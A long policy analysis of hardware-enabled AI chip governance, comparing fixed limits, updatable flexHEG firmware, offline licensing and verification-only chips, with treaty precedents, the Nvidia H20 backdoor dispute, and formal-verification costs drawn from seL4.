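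Barbara Koremenos studied a different uncertainty in *Loosening the Ties That Bind* (2001). States often can't tell at the start how an agreement will divide the gains, and they learn this from experience. In her model, the greater that uncertainty, the more states benefit from signing for a limited time and then renegotiating. Her case study is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 for 25 years and which its members extended indefinitely in 1995. Flexibility is less valuable when unrelated events make it hard to see how well an agreement is working. This may be a problem for AI rules, because a year without a disaster could be due to a training cap or to luck.

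The 1987 Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a legal example of an updatable rule. It first required industrialised countries to halve their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the late 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. They did this by adjustment, a procedure for tightening limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. Under the present text, the parties must first try to reach consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds majority is enough, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. Six months after formal notice, the decision normally binds every party, including those that voted against it, and national legislatures don't have to ratify it.

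To add a new chemical, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Amendments also take longer. The 1990 adjustment took effect in March 1991, but an amendment from the same meeting, which added chemicals such as carbon tetrachloride, did not enter into force until August 1992. Petrie and Aarne similarly suggest making changes to a number easier to approve than changes to the whole firmware.

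The parties have so far adopted every adjustment by consensus, so nobody knows how a state would react to being outvoted on something important. Three other differences weaken the protocol as a precedent for chips.

- The protocol limits what countries produce and import. When the parties brought the end date forward, people who owned refrigerators containing CFCs could keep using them. A forced update changes equipment that its owner has already paid for.
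- A government carries out an adjustment through its own laws and can delay or refuse, at some diplomatic cost. A chip with expired firmware stops working whatever its government decides.
- A party can withdraw with a year's notice once the treaty's first limits have bound it for four years. A state whose chips accept only the approvers' signatures has no such exit, unless it can make or buy other chips.

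Rosendorff and Milner's argument also concerns relief for one state under pressure, whereas the flexHEG update procedure lets the group change the rules for everyone. An escape clause on chips might instead let a state run one training job above the cap if it announced the run and accepted a lower allowance the following year. The treaty research supports such a clause more directly than it supports letting a group tighten the rules on a reluctant member.

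### Who has to sign

Aarne and Petrie start from a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, all of whom must sign each new rule to prevent any one of them from using the rules for its own political ends. But this means the group can add a restriction only when its most risk-tolerant member agrees. Suppose the cap is 10^26 operations, and three states would prefer 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26. If all three must sign, the cap stays where it is, but if two signatures are enough, the first two states can lower it to 10^25. A larger group gives more protection against abuse, but it is slower and more likely to include a very risk-tolerant member.

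The result also depends on where the cap starts. If it started at 10^24, the most cautious state could block any increase. Requiring unanimity therefore favours whichever state prefers the current rule, and the most risk-tolerant state sets the level only when the rules start out loose.

If firmware is designed to expire, its approvers' failure to agree can shut down every chip, and any approver could threaten this to extract concessions. A state that had found a way around the rules on its own chips could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign. Letting a smaller group extend the current version reduces this danger, but the size of that group is hard to choose. If extension needs a majority of three approvers, two states could together refuse to extend until the third met their demands.

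If one signature were enough for an extension, an approver could publicly sign a strict new rule and secretly extend the old one for its own data centres. Chips running on the extension could not detect that a newer version existed. Attestation would expose some of this, but the state could claim that those chips had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, so the approver can't issue two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

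The main alternative is a vote in which k of n votes are enough. A state can then block a rule by itself only if it has more than n − k votes, since the others then can't reach k without it. If seven of ten votes are needed, a state needs four to block a rule. Aarne and Petrie put the figure at n − k or more, which is one vote too few. If a state has fewer votes, the others could, for example, pass a rule that slows down a type of chip or model used mainly in that state, to punish it in a political dispute or to force it to share its technology. The major states would therefore probably insist on enough votes for a veto.

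Some states might accept the risk of being outvoted. Aarne and Petrie point out that a supermajority could restrain a state that was becoming too powerful, and that a government might welcome this if it is unsure whether it would ever be that state. Smaller countries could share one approver's vote, which would give them some influence as a group but not individually. The Montreal Protocol's double majority similarly protects developing countries as a group, but not a developing country that the others vote against.

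The number of parties needed to switch chips off can differ from the number needed to change the rules. Petrie and colleagues describe licences that any one of several governments could issue. If five governments could each license a chip, all five would have to refuse before it stopped working. This protection also means that one friendly government could keep a smuggled chip running.

### Restricting future approvers in advance

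Dalrymple's original concept would have let the first rules restrict later ones, making much of this trust unnecessary. By April 2025, Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, had concluded that such restrictions were "most likely not feasible", at least in early versions.

The restriction is hard to state precisely. Suppose the permanent rule says that no update may require a chip to contact the authorities. An approver could then write a rule that every training run needs a fresh code from a government website. That rule doesn't tell the chip to report anything, but the owner has to contact the government to get the code. Designers would need a formal language for writing rules, and they would have to define ideas such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" in it. The language has to be general enough to express rules nobody has thought of yet, and simple enough for people to reason about.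 Aarne and Petrie add that a ban on rules that favour particular states is just as hard to define.

A limit on a number is easy to write. A chip needs only two comparisons to check that a new cap lies between 10^24 and 10^26. But approvers who can replace all the firmware can delete the comparisons, so the check has to sit in a layer that no update can change. Any mistake in that layer is permanent. The check would also constrain only the cap, so the approvers could still add some other rule. Petrie and colleagues add that the people with the power to write the first rules may not want to limit themselves.

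A ratchet, which allows rules only to become more permissive, would be fairly simple to build. Designers could just leave updates optional, since owners will install only the versions that give them more freedom. A buyer could then judge the worst case at purchase, as with a fixed limit. Aarne and Petrie imagine states using a ratchet after a serious AI incident, first banning all large workloads and then adding exceptions as they learned which were safe. But owners could refuse security repairs, and the cap on workloads could never be lowered as training methods improved, so it would have to start very low.

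Petrie and colleagues settle on a more modest substitute that they think comes closest to the spirit of the original idea. Chips would only produce proof of what they had done, as in a verification-based agreement, and owners could not be forced to accept an update. No one would have to keep signing extensions, which is one of the burdens in the table, and an approver could no longer impose a new rule. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a state could still legally require owners to supply proofs, though the device itself would not force them to.

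Updatable rules could perhaps be combined with binding commitments, in which an owner locks its own chips into a rule for a fixed period, can't undo this early, and can prove to others that the lock is in place. This is close to what Kydland and Prescott wanted, because the party that might later be tempted to change course restricts itself in advance. Two states could exchange such commitments in stages. If they took turns locking a tenth of their chips, the gap between their locked shares would never exceed a tenth. They could also renew early, so that with six-month terms renewed after three months, a state that failed to renew would give its rival three months' warning. The rule could still change at each renewal, but only if the owner agreed. For commitments between states, this keeps much of the flexibility without giving outsiders power over anyone's chips. It would not constrain an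 owner who never wanted to commit, such as a smuggler.

### The dispute over backdoors and kill switches

The public argument has mostly been about location checks and kill switches, which disable a chip remotely, and few of those involved have mentioned flexHEG. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged risks of backdoors, or hidden ways into a system, in its H20 chip. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) gives the notice in English. The notice named no specific flaw, but cited a call by American lawmakers for tracking features on exported chips and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking its chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

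A summons carries no penalty under Chinese law, but it can lead to a formal security review. The American memory maker Micron failed such a review in May 2023, and Geopolitechs reports that some operators of critical infrastructure then had to stop using its products. Ten days before the H20 summons, China's Ministry of State Security warned that manufacturers might control foreign chips remotely and suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese ones.

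Nvidia denied having any means of remote access or control, Tang reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (2025). Days later it published a longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) attributes to its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. In the statement, Nvidia argues that a built-in control is a single point of failure that hackers will eventually find, and compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia accepts optional software, such as monitoring tools, that customers run with their knowledge and consent.

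The statement's objection is to a control that somebody else can use after the sale, which would include both an expiring licence and a forced update. It can't be to hardware limits in general, since Nvidia had already made the H20 by permanently disabling most of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law made similar points about the Chip Security Act. It warned that the same chips would go into American hospitals, businesses and government systems, so an attacker who learned to exploit the mechanism could threaten them too. Like Nvidia, it cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

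Clipper supports the critics' case less directly than they suggest, because it is better evidence that owners will find ways around a control than that criminals will take it over. The researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could forge the field that gave the government access. Its checksum was only 16 bits, so a user could find a fake field that passed by trying about 65,000 possibilities. The flaw let users keep the encryption and shut the government out, but it did not let strangers listen in. Owners could also try to get around a fixed limit.

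Supporters of the Act replied that location checks don't need any of these features. According to CAIS Action Fund, the software would locate a chip to within about 50 miles and could not read its work or slow it down. Companies would hold the data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion. Clipper, by contrast, needed new hardware and was built to read private messages. CAIS Action Fund also cites Nvidia's own statement that software features under the user's control are not hardware backdoors.

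This is a good answer to the charge that location checks amount to a kill switch, but it doesn't address a buyer's worry about the next update. CAIS Action Fund presents it as an advantage that Nvidia could add the checks with a software update. A buyer could reasonably ask what else the company might add the same way.

The table sorts the main complaints by what they are about.

| Complaint | What it concerns | Does it apply to a fixed limit? |
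|---|---|---|
| Someone could switch chips off from a distance | Remote disabling | Not to a simple cap on speed |
| A modest requirement could grow after the sale | Updatability | No |
| Thieves could take over the control | Both | Hardly, since there is no remote command to steal |
| The user can't remove the control | Both | Yes |
| A regulator could track the chip | Neither | Yes, if the chip has a signing key |
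| Older chips keep their flaws | Neither | Yes, and more strongly, since updates are the usual remedy |
| Extra parts cost speed and power | Neither | Yes, if the limit needs extra parts |
| Foreign customers may buy elsewhere | Both | Yes, since a limited chip is worth less to them |

A chip can have remote disabling without updatability, or the reverse, though critics often combine the two. A chip that needs a new licence every month can be switched off remotely even if its rules never change. A chip that accepts new rules only when its owner chooses to install them is updatable but cannot be switched off remotely. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law groups offline licensing with fixed sets and says that either could create a backdoor. That complaint fits offline licensing well, but it hardly fits a fixed set with a permanent list of partners, because nobody can send a chip in such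 a set a command to change its behaviour.

The H20 case also weakens the claim that a buyer can judge a fixed chip once and then stop worrying. The limit on the chip's arithmetic was permanent, and anyone could measure it. But Chinese officials were asking whether the chip also contained a hidden means of control, and measuring its speed couldn't settle that. A fixed limit saves the buyer from trusting future rule-makers only if the buyer can also establish that the chip has no such control.

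Nvidia has since shown how a seller's terms can change even when the hardware stays the same. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that certain cloud companies outside the United States will have to use Nvidia's chip-tracking software. In 2025 the company had defended software of this general kind as optional and under the customer's control. The required software is not a kill switch, and Nvidia announced the requirement openly.

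## The cost of added complexity

Even if a buyer trusts everyone who signs the updates, the system that enforces the rules still has to work, and some designs are far more complex than others.

The simplest limit is a disabled circuit. The manufacturer switches off part of the chip in the factory and measures the result before shipping. The limit then holds unless somebody finds a way to switch the circuit back on. A cap on link speed is similar, and neither limit contains decision-making code.

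A chip that checks a signed number, such as a licence for a certain amount of work, needs more parts. O'Gara and colleagues divide a licensing system into the licence, a usage meter, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out. The chip must also check signatures and remember which licences it has used. The code can still be short. Petrie and Aarne's sketch of a check for approving updates is about two dozen lines long, though it calls longer routines for hashing and signatures.

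A general-purpose processor that assesses workloads needs all of this. It must also monitor the chip's work, run software that interprets it, and combine its results with those of thousands of other devices, some of which will fail during the job.

| Design | What must work on each chip | What must work between chips | Effect of one faulty chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled circuit or link-speed cap | The circuit stays off | Nothing | That chip runs faster |
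| Signed number | Signature check, protected memory, meter, throttle | Nothing | That chip runs too long or stops |
| Workload judge | All of the above, plus access to the work, a casing, and software that interprets the work | Device identities, encryption, shared records | The total for the whole cluster may be wrong |

The last column matters for security as well as reliability. If each chip enforces a limit alone, an owner who wants to escape it has to defeat every chip. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a limit on how chips combine could fail after an attacker compromises only a few of them.

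### Counting operations across a cluster

A cap on training compute needs extra machinery to avoid the double counting described earlier. If every device simply added the totals it received to its own, the error would grow with every exchange. If two chips each do one unit of work per step and then swap totals, both totals are 2 after one step, which is correct. After two steps both are 6, although the chips have done only 4 units between them, and after ten steps both are 2,046 instead of 20. Devices that counted this way would soon halt small, legal runs.

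The list of separate counts that Petrie and Aarne propose instead works like this:

1. The operator switches every chip off for long enough to erase its memory. Each device then picks a new session number and sets its count to zero.
2. When a chip sends data, its device attaches the whole list of counts.
3. The receiving device copies any entries it lacks. Where both lists have an entry for the same chip, it keeps the larger count.

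A chip's count never goes down, so the larger of two figures for it is the later one and already includes the smaller. The sum of the list therefore counts each operation only once.

The list can still overcount, because it records how much work could have contributed to the data. If a chip spent the morning on another job and didn't restart, the total would include that job's work. The list can also undercount. If 1,000 chips each attempt a practice problem and only the successful one sends its answer on, the other 999 may leave no entry, although the developer needed all the attempts.

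Chips also often begin sending a result before they finish computing it, so a count attached at the start would be too low. Petrie and Aarne would have the device add an allowance to that count and stop the transmission if the chip exceeds it. Incoming data would have to wait until the transmission ended. The allowance makes the count slightly too high, but the error doesn't build up, because receiving devices keep the largest count instead of adding them.

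Even a perfect count of the cluster's own work would miss computation done elsewhere, since outside data arrives with no record of the computation used to produce it. A file labelled as training text could contain the results of another large computation. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the device record a hash of all outside data. An auditor who has inspected the data, perhaps by tracing a random sample to its human sources, could then sign the same hash. Without that signature, the device could impose a delay. The three-month wait described earlier slows down a developer who runs one job after another. For jobs that run side by side, a delay of a few seconds might be enough because they have to exchange results constantly, provided the device has room to store the data for that long. Some data, such as questions from users, can't wait for an audit or a delay. Petrie and Aarne would let small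 amounts through and log them, so that they couldn't add up to a large amount unnoticed.

Engineers have to write every one of these rules correctly, and a disabled circuit needs none of them.

### What a proof of correctness costs

Testing shows that a program works in the cases tested. In formal verification, engineers write a precise specification of what the program should do and prove that the code always meets it, and a computer checks every step of the proof. The best-documented large example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart).

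Klein (2009) reported that the seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C code and that its proof was 200,000 lines long, about 23 lines of proof for each line of code. The proof took about 20 person-years, of which about 9 went into general tools and methods and 11 into seL4 itself. The team expected the proof for a similar new kernel to take 6 person-years. *Proof Statistics*, from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the whole effort, including design, at about 25 person-years, and at less than 10 if the group did it again.

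Testing and early use found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof then found another 144. Many were simple slips, but a large share could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

The dollar cost is less certain. Klein cites an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 a line for conventional high-level security certification, which would come to $87 million for seL4. Trustworthy Systems gives the rule as $1,000 a line, or $8.7 million. An older Trustworthy Systems document puts the cost of formally verified software at $200 to $400 a line, or $1.7 million to $3.5 million for code of seL4's size.

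The original proof did not cover the start-up code or 600 lines of assembly code, and it assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly. The hardware assumption is reasonable for a computer whose owner wants it to work, but a guarantee processor has to withstand tampering by its owner. The proof also shows only that the code matches its specification. If the specification of a training run leaves something out, the device will too, even if the proof is perfect.

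Nobody knows how long flexHEG firmware would be. Software that interpreted the work of several makers' chips could easily be much longer than seL4. O'Gara and colleagues think proving every component correct in all relevant circumstances would probably be infeasible, and suggest concentrating on the most security-critical ones. The update check and key storage are obvious candidates.

Two open-source projects, OpenTitan and Caliptra, have already done much of that work. Both are designs for a root of trust, a small block of circuitry that checks a larger chip's firmware and protects its keys. Google and its partners announced OpenTitan in 2019, and a manufacturer began producing commercial chips based on it in 2025. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra, which is meant for data-centre chips, in 2022. Petrie and colleagues suggest extending designs like these into a guarantee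 processor. But a root of trust doesn't assess AI workloads, so the developers would have to write and check that part themselves.

Petrie and colleagues call it implausible that anyone could justify treating such devices as essentially flawless before they are widely used, even after laboratory work. They therefore think early versions will need occasional physical inspections.

### Proving it again after an update

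A proof applies to one version of the code. Klein describes how much work it took the seL4 team to repair their proof after different kinds of code changes.

| Change to seL4 | Work to prove it again |
|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | Little, roughly in proportion to the change |
| New function that combines existing ones | Less than one person-week, after one day to design and write it |
| Large new features that altered 12% of the existing prototype and added another 37% | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
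| New kind of single-use permission, affecting less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort |

The last change was small but took a lot of work because it broke assumptions throughout the kernel. A post on the seL4 mailing list calls predicting how much work a new proof will take "a bit of a black art".

For chips, this means changing a number takes much less work than changing a rule. One proof can cover every cap between 10^24 and 10^26 operations, so moving the cap within that range requires no new proof. A rule that treated reinforcement learning differently could break assumptions throughout the counting code. If the approvers made such a change every three months and each change took one person-year to prove, five years of updates would take 20 person-years, as much as the original seL4 proof. Dalrymple's ten-minute updates could only change numbers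 or switch between rules that engineers had already checked.

Dalrymple expects AI to make formal verification much cheaper. Proof writing suits AI models because the checker rejects a wrong proof, so a mistake wastes computing time but doesn't reach the chip. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a small language model on steps from existing seL4 proofs and tested it on 660 theorems whose proofs were not in the training data. It proved 51.67 percent of them. The best earlier result was 27.06 percent, by GPT-4 on a different set of 340 theorems. The new model also proved 53.88 percent of 451 theorems from three other security projects.

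These results don't mean that the work has halved. The researchers gave the model the statement of each theorem, along with definitions and helper results that experts had worked out. For a new rule, someone first has to decide what to prove and find the helper results. Klein reports that in the first and larger stage of the seL4 proof, 80 percent of the effort went into establishing invariants, facts that stay true whatever the kernel does. The theorems the model solved were also probably easier than the ones it missed.

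Other research shows similar difficulties. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes two reasoning models that recognised a theorem as coming from seL4 but misused one of the project's own proof commands. *PROMISE* (2026) tests a proof-writing method on 223 seL4 theorems using GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model. Much stronger models exist now, so a well-funded team could probably do better than these studies suggest.

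The ratio of lines of proof to lines of code is a poor measure of progress. microkerneldude's *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) criticises such comparisons as misleading, and reproduces a table from a peer-reviewed paper that lists 20 lines of proof per line of code for seL4 and between 5 and 15 for newer systems.

### Flaws that reach every chip

Chips with the same firmware have the same flaws, so whoever first finds a flaw may be able to exploit it on all of them. Owners of most products want flaws repaired because attackers could use the flaws against them. O'Gara and colleagues note that with these chips, the users could be the attackers. An owner who wants to escape a rule has a reason to keep a flaw secret, so the approvers would hear about fewer flaws and might have to pay people to look for them.

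Firmware at least allows a repair. In 2017 researchers found a weakness in the way a widely used security chip generated keys. The weakness affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards, and the government let cardholders install a fix over the internet. In 2019 a researcher disclosed a flaw in the read-only start-up code of several generations of iPhone, and Apple could not remove it from phones it had already sold. But an update repairs a device only if the device still accepts it, so a flaw in the update check may be as permanent as a flaw in the circuitry.

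The balance depends on how likely flaws are and how long they last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fixed limit has a 5 percent chance of a serious flaw, which would last for the chip's five-year life. The expected exposure is 0.05 × 60 = 3 months. Suppose that the more complicated updatable device has a 30 percent chance of a flaw at the start, that each of its 20 updates has a 2 percent chance of adding another, and that a repair takes r months to reach every chip. Its expected exposure is about

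(0.30 + 20 × 0.02) × r = 0.7r

This is less than 3 months only if r is below about 4.3 months. If owners take the full three months to install an update, the defenders have less than six weeks to notice a flaw, write the repair and collect the signatures. If better checking lowered the risk per update to 0.5 percent, they would have about four and a half months. Requiring monthly updates would shorten the installation time but would also mean 60 updates in five years. If each carried the original 2 percent risk, r would have to be below 2 months, leaving the defenders only about one month.

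### Estimated overheads

The seL4 figures come from a finished project. The figures for flexHEG are estimates or calculations, and none comes from a working device.

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting an H100's traffic with other chips, its memory, or the rest of the server | 3%, 11% or 0.5% of its computing power | Calculation |
| Casing that shows signs of tampering | 2 to 10 person-years | Estimate |
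| Guarantee processor, including a study of existing ones | 12 to 44 person-years | Estimate |
| Software that records and checks what the chips did | About 24 person-years | Estimate |
| Software that applies the rules to those records | 4 to 14 person-years or more | Estimate |
| Whole development programme | $10 million to $100 million | Estimate |
| Extra price of each chip | Plausibly a small percentage | Guess by O'Gara and colleagues |

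The person-years in Petrie and Aarne's plan total 42 to 92. The plan includes testing and attacks on the design by outside teams, but no separate time for formal proof. A proof on the scale of seL4's, at 6 to 20 person-years, would add 7 to 48 percent to that total.

The encryption figures all rest on one assumption. Petrie and Aarne suppose that encrypting and authenticating a byte takes about 75 simple operations, and they compare the total with the H100's speed. For the links between chips, this gives

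900 × 10^9 × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3.4%

The paper's printed formula for traffic with the rest of the server mistakenly reuses the memory's speed, which would give a loss of 11 percent. The reported loss of 0.5 percent is correct for the 128 gigabytes a second given elsewhere in the paper. If each byte took 150 operations, all three figures would double. On 10,000 chips, a 3 percent loss equals the work of 300 chips, and an 11 percent loss equals the work of 1,100. Dedicated encryption circuits would avoid most of this loss but take up space on the chip.

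False alarms are a separate drawback. O'Gara and colleagues point out that even a rare fault becomes a problem in a cluster of thousands of chips. If each device raised one false alarm every 100 years on average, 10,000 devices would raise about 17 during a two-month training run. These alarms would be a nuisance if they only paused the work, but the operator would lose about 17 chips if each alarm permanently disabled a device.

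### A simple limit soon or a flexible one late

Petrie and Aarne think a retrofit or firmware version could be ready in two to four years if it proves easy to integrate. Otherwise, they expect it would have to wait for chipmakers to redesign their products. O'Gara and colleagues warn that delay could greatly reduce the value of any such mechanism, because manufacturers keep selling chips without it. For this reason, they see particular value in designs that fit existing chips and consider those that need major changes to the chip less promising.

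Suppose a simple limit could go into all new chips one year from now and a flexible one in four years. If computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, the chips without any limit would have 2.5 times today's total capacity in the first case and 39 times in the second. But if the simple limit were a compute threshold and training methods improved threefold a year, the threshold would be 27 times too high by the time the flexible chips appeared. The flexible limit would therefore fit the danger better but cover far fewer chips, and it would come too late to help if the danger is only two years away.

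Petrie and colleagues reply that partial versions would be useful before the full version is finished. Less secure devices could help a domestic regulator. A few prototypes that rival states trusted could let them test one another's models, and even a device they didn't fully trust would add to their other evidence. Better hardware security would also help protect model weights from theft. Petrie and Aarne suggest working on quicker, simpler methods alongside the ambitious ones. If a full record of the chips' work proved too hard to produce, the same processor and casing could support a cruder check based on patterns of use.

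This is a good argument for starting the research, but a weaker one for delaying a simple limit until the flexible one is ready. Most of the partial versions produce evidence, and none could reliably stop a rival state's training run. Petrie and colleagues also expect verification technology to matter more once powerful AI has transformed the world, but that doesn't help a government that needs a limit before then.

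## Designs between the two, and when each is the better choice

Several designs are nearly as simple as a fixed hardware limit but still allow the rule to change. It can change through the chip's firmware, a licence issuer, the law, or the next generation of chips.

Suppose officials want to lower a cap on training runs from 10^26 operations to 10^25. With flexible firmware, the approvers sign a file containing the new number and the chips apply it. With licences, the issuer can stop approving customers who plan runs above the new cap, and the chips don't change. If the flexibility is in the law, the chips keep signing the same records, and a legislature or treaty body changes what owners must prove with them. If the rule can change only with the next generation of chips, the manufacturer puts the new number into chips it hasn't made yet, and existing chips keep the old one.

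### One changeable number

The simplest updatable rule is a fixed circuit that compares one quantity with a stored number that an authorised signer can replace. The update file needs only the new number, a version number and a signature. Since no new code reaches the chip, engineers have to check the mechanism only once.

Counting operations across a cluster requires complicated mechanisms, so a cap on the number of linked chips is a more practical start. O'Gara and colleagues would let a regulator set this cap according to what each owner is authorised to do. A single cap for everyone could end up restricting small users. Suppose the cap starts at 256 chips and training methods improve threefold a year. To keep what one group of linked chips can train constant, the cap would have to fall to 85 after one year and 9 after three. A university with 64 linked chips would lose its fast connections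 during the second year without having changed what it does. The regulator could exempt the university, but it would then be judging customers one by one, as a licence issuer does.

Updating the cap can keep up with algorithmic progress only while the capped quantity still matters. If developers learn to train with very little communication between chips, no cap on communication will help. This design could help enforce a later treaty that limits the linking of chips, but not one that requires safety tests.

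### Offline licensing

Offline licensing, which Kulp and colleagues proposed alongside the fixed set, lets the licence issuer set the policy. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes much the same mechanism under the name "operating license". Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (2024) sets out a minimal version that a manufacturer might deliver as a firmware update.

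1. The owner sends the chip's identification number to the regulator, by email if necessary. The regulator can also ask where the chip is and what the owner wants it for.
2. If the regulator approves, it signs a small file containing the chip's number, a licence number and an allowance, which in Petrie's example is 10^15 clock cycles. The manufacturer can deliver the file but can't approve one itself.
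3. The chip checks that the file has the right chip number, a sensible allowance and a valid signature. The licence number must also be higher than that of any licence the chip has already used.
4. The chip records the licence number in protected memory, so that the owner can't use the file again, and adds the allowance to its meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. An H100 performs about 1.8 billion cycles a second, so the allowance lasts a little over six days.
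6. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it refuses to compute.

If the regulator turns against the owner on the third day, the chip keeps working for another three days, or longer if the owner has saved up licences. Petrie suggests that regulators could demand attestation that the owner has used its old licences before they issue more.

The protected memory also limits how short a licence can be. Petrie would record used licences in tiny fuses that can't be reset, and he guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. Six-day licences would use about 284 fuses in five years. To last five years, a chip with 100 spare fuses would need licences of at least 18 days, which would delay the effect of the regulator's decisions. Switching off the chip also loses the rest of the current licence, so frequent restarts would use up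 the fuses faster. The chip could instead send a new request containing random data each time it needs a licence, which avoids the fuses but makes the system more complicated.

The issuer can change its policy at any time, so licensing can follow algorithmic progress without updating the chips. But a cycle counter can't distinguish training from other work. One of these licences covers about 10^21 operations at full speed. A training run of 10^26 operations would use about 90,000 licences, and so would a cloud company that kept the same chips equally busy answering customers' questions. To find large training runs, the issuer has to rely on the owners' applications or demand other evidence before it renews a licence.

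O'Gara and colleagues point to a commercial precedent for licensing, Intel On Demand, which makes customers buy licences to unlock some functions of Intel chips. Petrie compares his design with the limits that Nvidia put on cryptocurrency mining in 2021, and thinks licensing would probably be simpler because the chip doesn't have to recognise a type of work. Within weeks of introducing the limits, Nvidia mistakenly released a test driver that removed them from one of its graphics cards. Petrie warns that licensing carries a similar risk, because a single flawed firmware release could be exploited indefinitely on any chip that accepts it.

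Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take three months, a more robust version six months, and deployment about a year. For chips already sold, he suggested making the update a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases. He expected hardware with better protection to take two to four years, which is close to CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a possible design for the stronger hardware. The chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, each doing a simple but necessary job, such as routing data left or right. Each block stops working when its own allowance runs out, so an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of a chip like the H100. But each block needs its own licence, so if a million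 chips renewed daily, the issuer would have to sign ten billion licences a day. It would have to keep its signing system running constantly and protect it from thieves. If the issuer lost every copy of its private key, all the chips would stop permanently.

Petrie would wire the issuer's public key into these blocks permanently, so that no one could replace it. This makes the chip more secure but less useful for a later treaty. If Washington holds the only matching private key, a treaty can't give Beijing an equal say by updating the chips. Washington could share the key, but Beijing couldn't know whether Washington had kept a copy. A chip meant for a later treaty would therefore need several states' keys from the start, or a less secure way of changing them.

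### Verification-only chips

A verification-only chip signs records of its work and never blocks anything, so the rules can remain in statutes and treaties. If a legislature lowers a reporting threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, owners only have to submit more of the signed counts their chips already produce. If it instead asks about the data used in training, owners of old chips can provide signed records only if the chips recorded that information.

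Much of this design already exists. CNAS points out that Google uses on-chip mechanisms to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Buyers also give up less control than they would under licensing, because nobody can stop their chips by withholding a signature.

The usefulness of signed records depends on how much the chips' owner fears exposure. CNAS distinguishes three kinds of setting. In a minimally adversarial setting, owners spend little on evasion and very much want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they spend heavily but still don't want to be caught. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend heavily and don't care who knows. Signed records can deter owners in the first two settings if the records are hard enough to fake. In the third, owners can stop supplying them.

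### New limits with each generation

A regulator can leave existing chips alone and require a new limit in each year's products. If the factory sets the limit with fuses, the manufacturer may be able to change it between production runs without redesigning the chip.

This works better the faster new chips outnumber old ones. Suppose officials choose the right threshold every January, total computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, and methods improve threefold a year. By the following December, 60 percent of capacity has a threshold three times too high, 24 percent has one nine times too high, and the remaining 16 percent has one at least 27 times too high. Updatable chips would all have thresholds about three times too high. The difference is modest for most of the world's capacity, but a developer trying to avoid the limit would use the oldest chips.

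For a later treaty, this approach offers limits on future production and nothing for the chips already in use.

Export thresholds in law work on the same principle. A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42–2 in January 2026 would set two thresholds for chip power, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Exporters would need a licence for chips above the lower threshold and could not sell chips above the higher one to countries of concern. Congress could also block a licence by joint resolution. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, endorsed a complaint that the bill would restrict the president's flexibility. The dispute was over who should have that flexibility, much like the dispute over who should sign an update.

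Governments can also give up some legal flexibility to get better hardware. In December 2024, CNAS proposed that the Commerce Department define a set of security features and promise that new restrictions would not apply to exported chips that had them. That would give manufacturers a reason to develop the features, but the government would have to keep its promise even if it later regretted the sales.

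### A guaranteed minimum

The baseline ruleset that a chip could fall back on when its firmware expires guarantees a minimum allowance of computing that later rules can't take away. Designers could add such a guarantee to licensing too. Petrie and colleagues compare the guarantee to a bill of rights.

If the minimum covers small clusters, the chip has to confirm that its cluster is small and has only a slow connection to the outside. If the minimum covers approved models, and authorities approve most of the popular ones, the chips that serve customers could run permanently without a licence, and only developers would need to apply for one. But irrevocable approval is risky, since people may not discover how a model can be misused until long after its release. Petrie and colleagues also warn that a state that can approve its own workloads could undermine an international agreement.

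The minimum makes buyers less dependent on the issuer. In the earlier example of a government tempted to slow down chips after selling them, the buyer refused to pay 80 for a chip that might end up worth only 40. If a guaranteed minimum kept the chip worth at least 85 to that buyer, the sale could go ahead even if the buyer expected the government to slow the chip down to that minimum.

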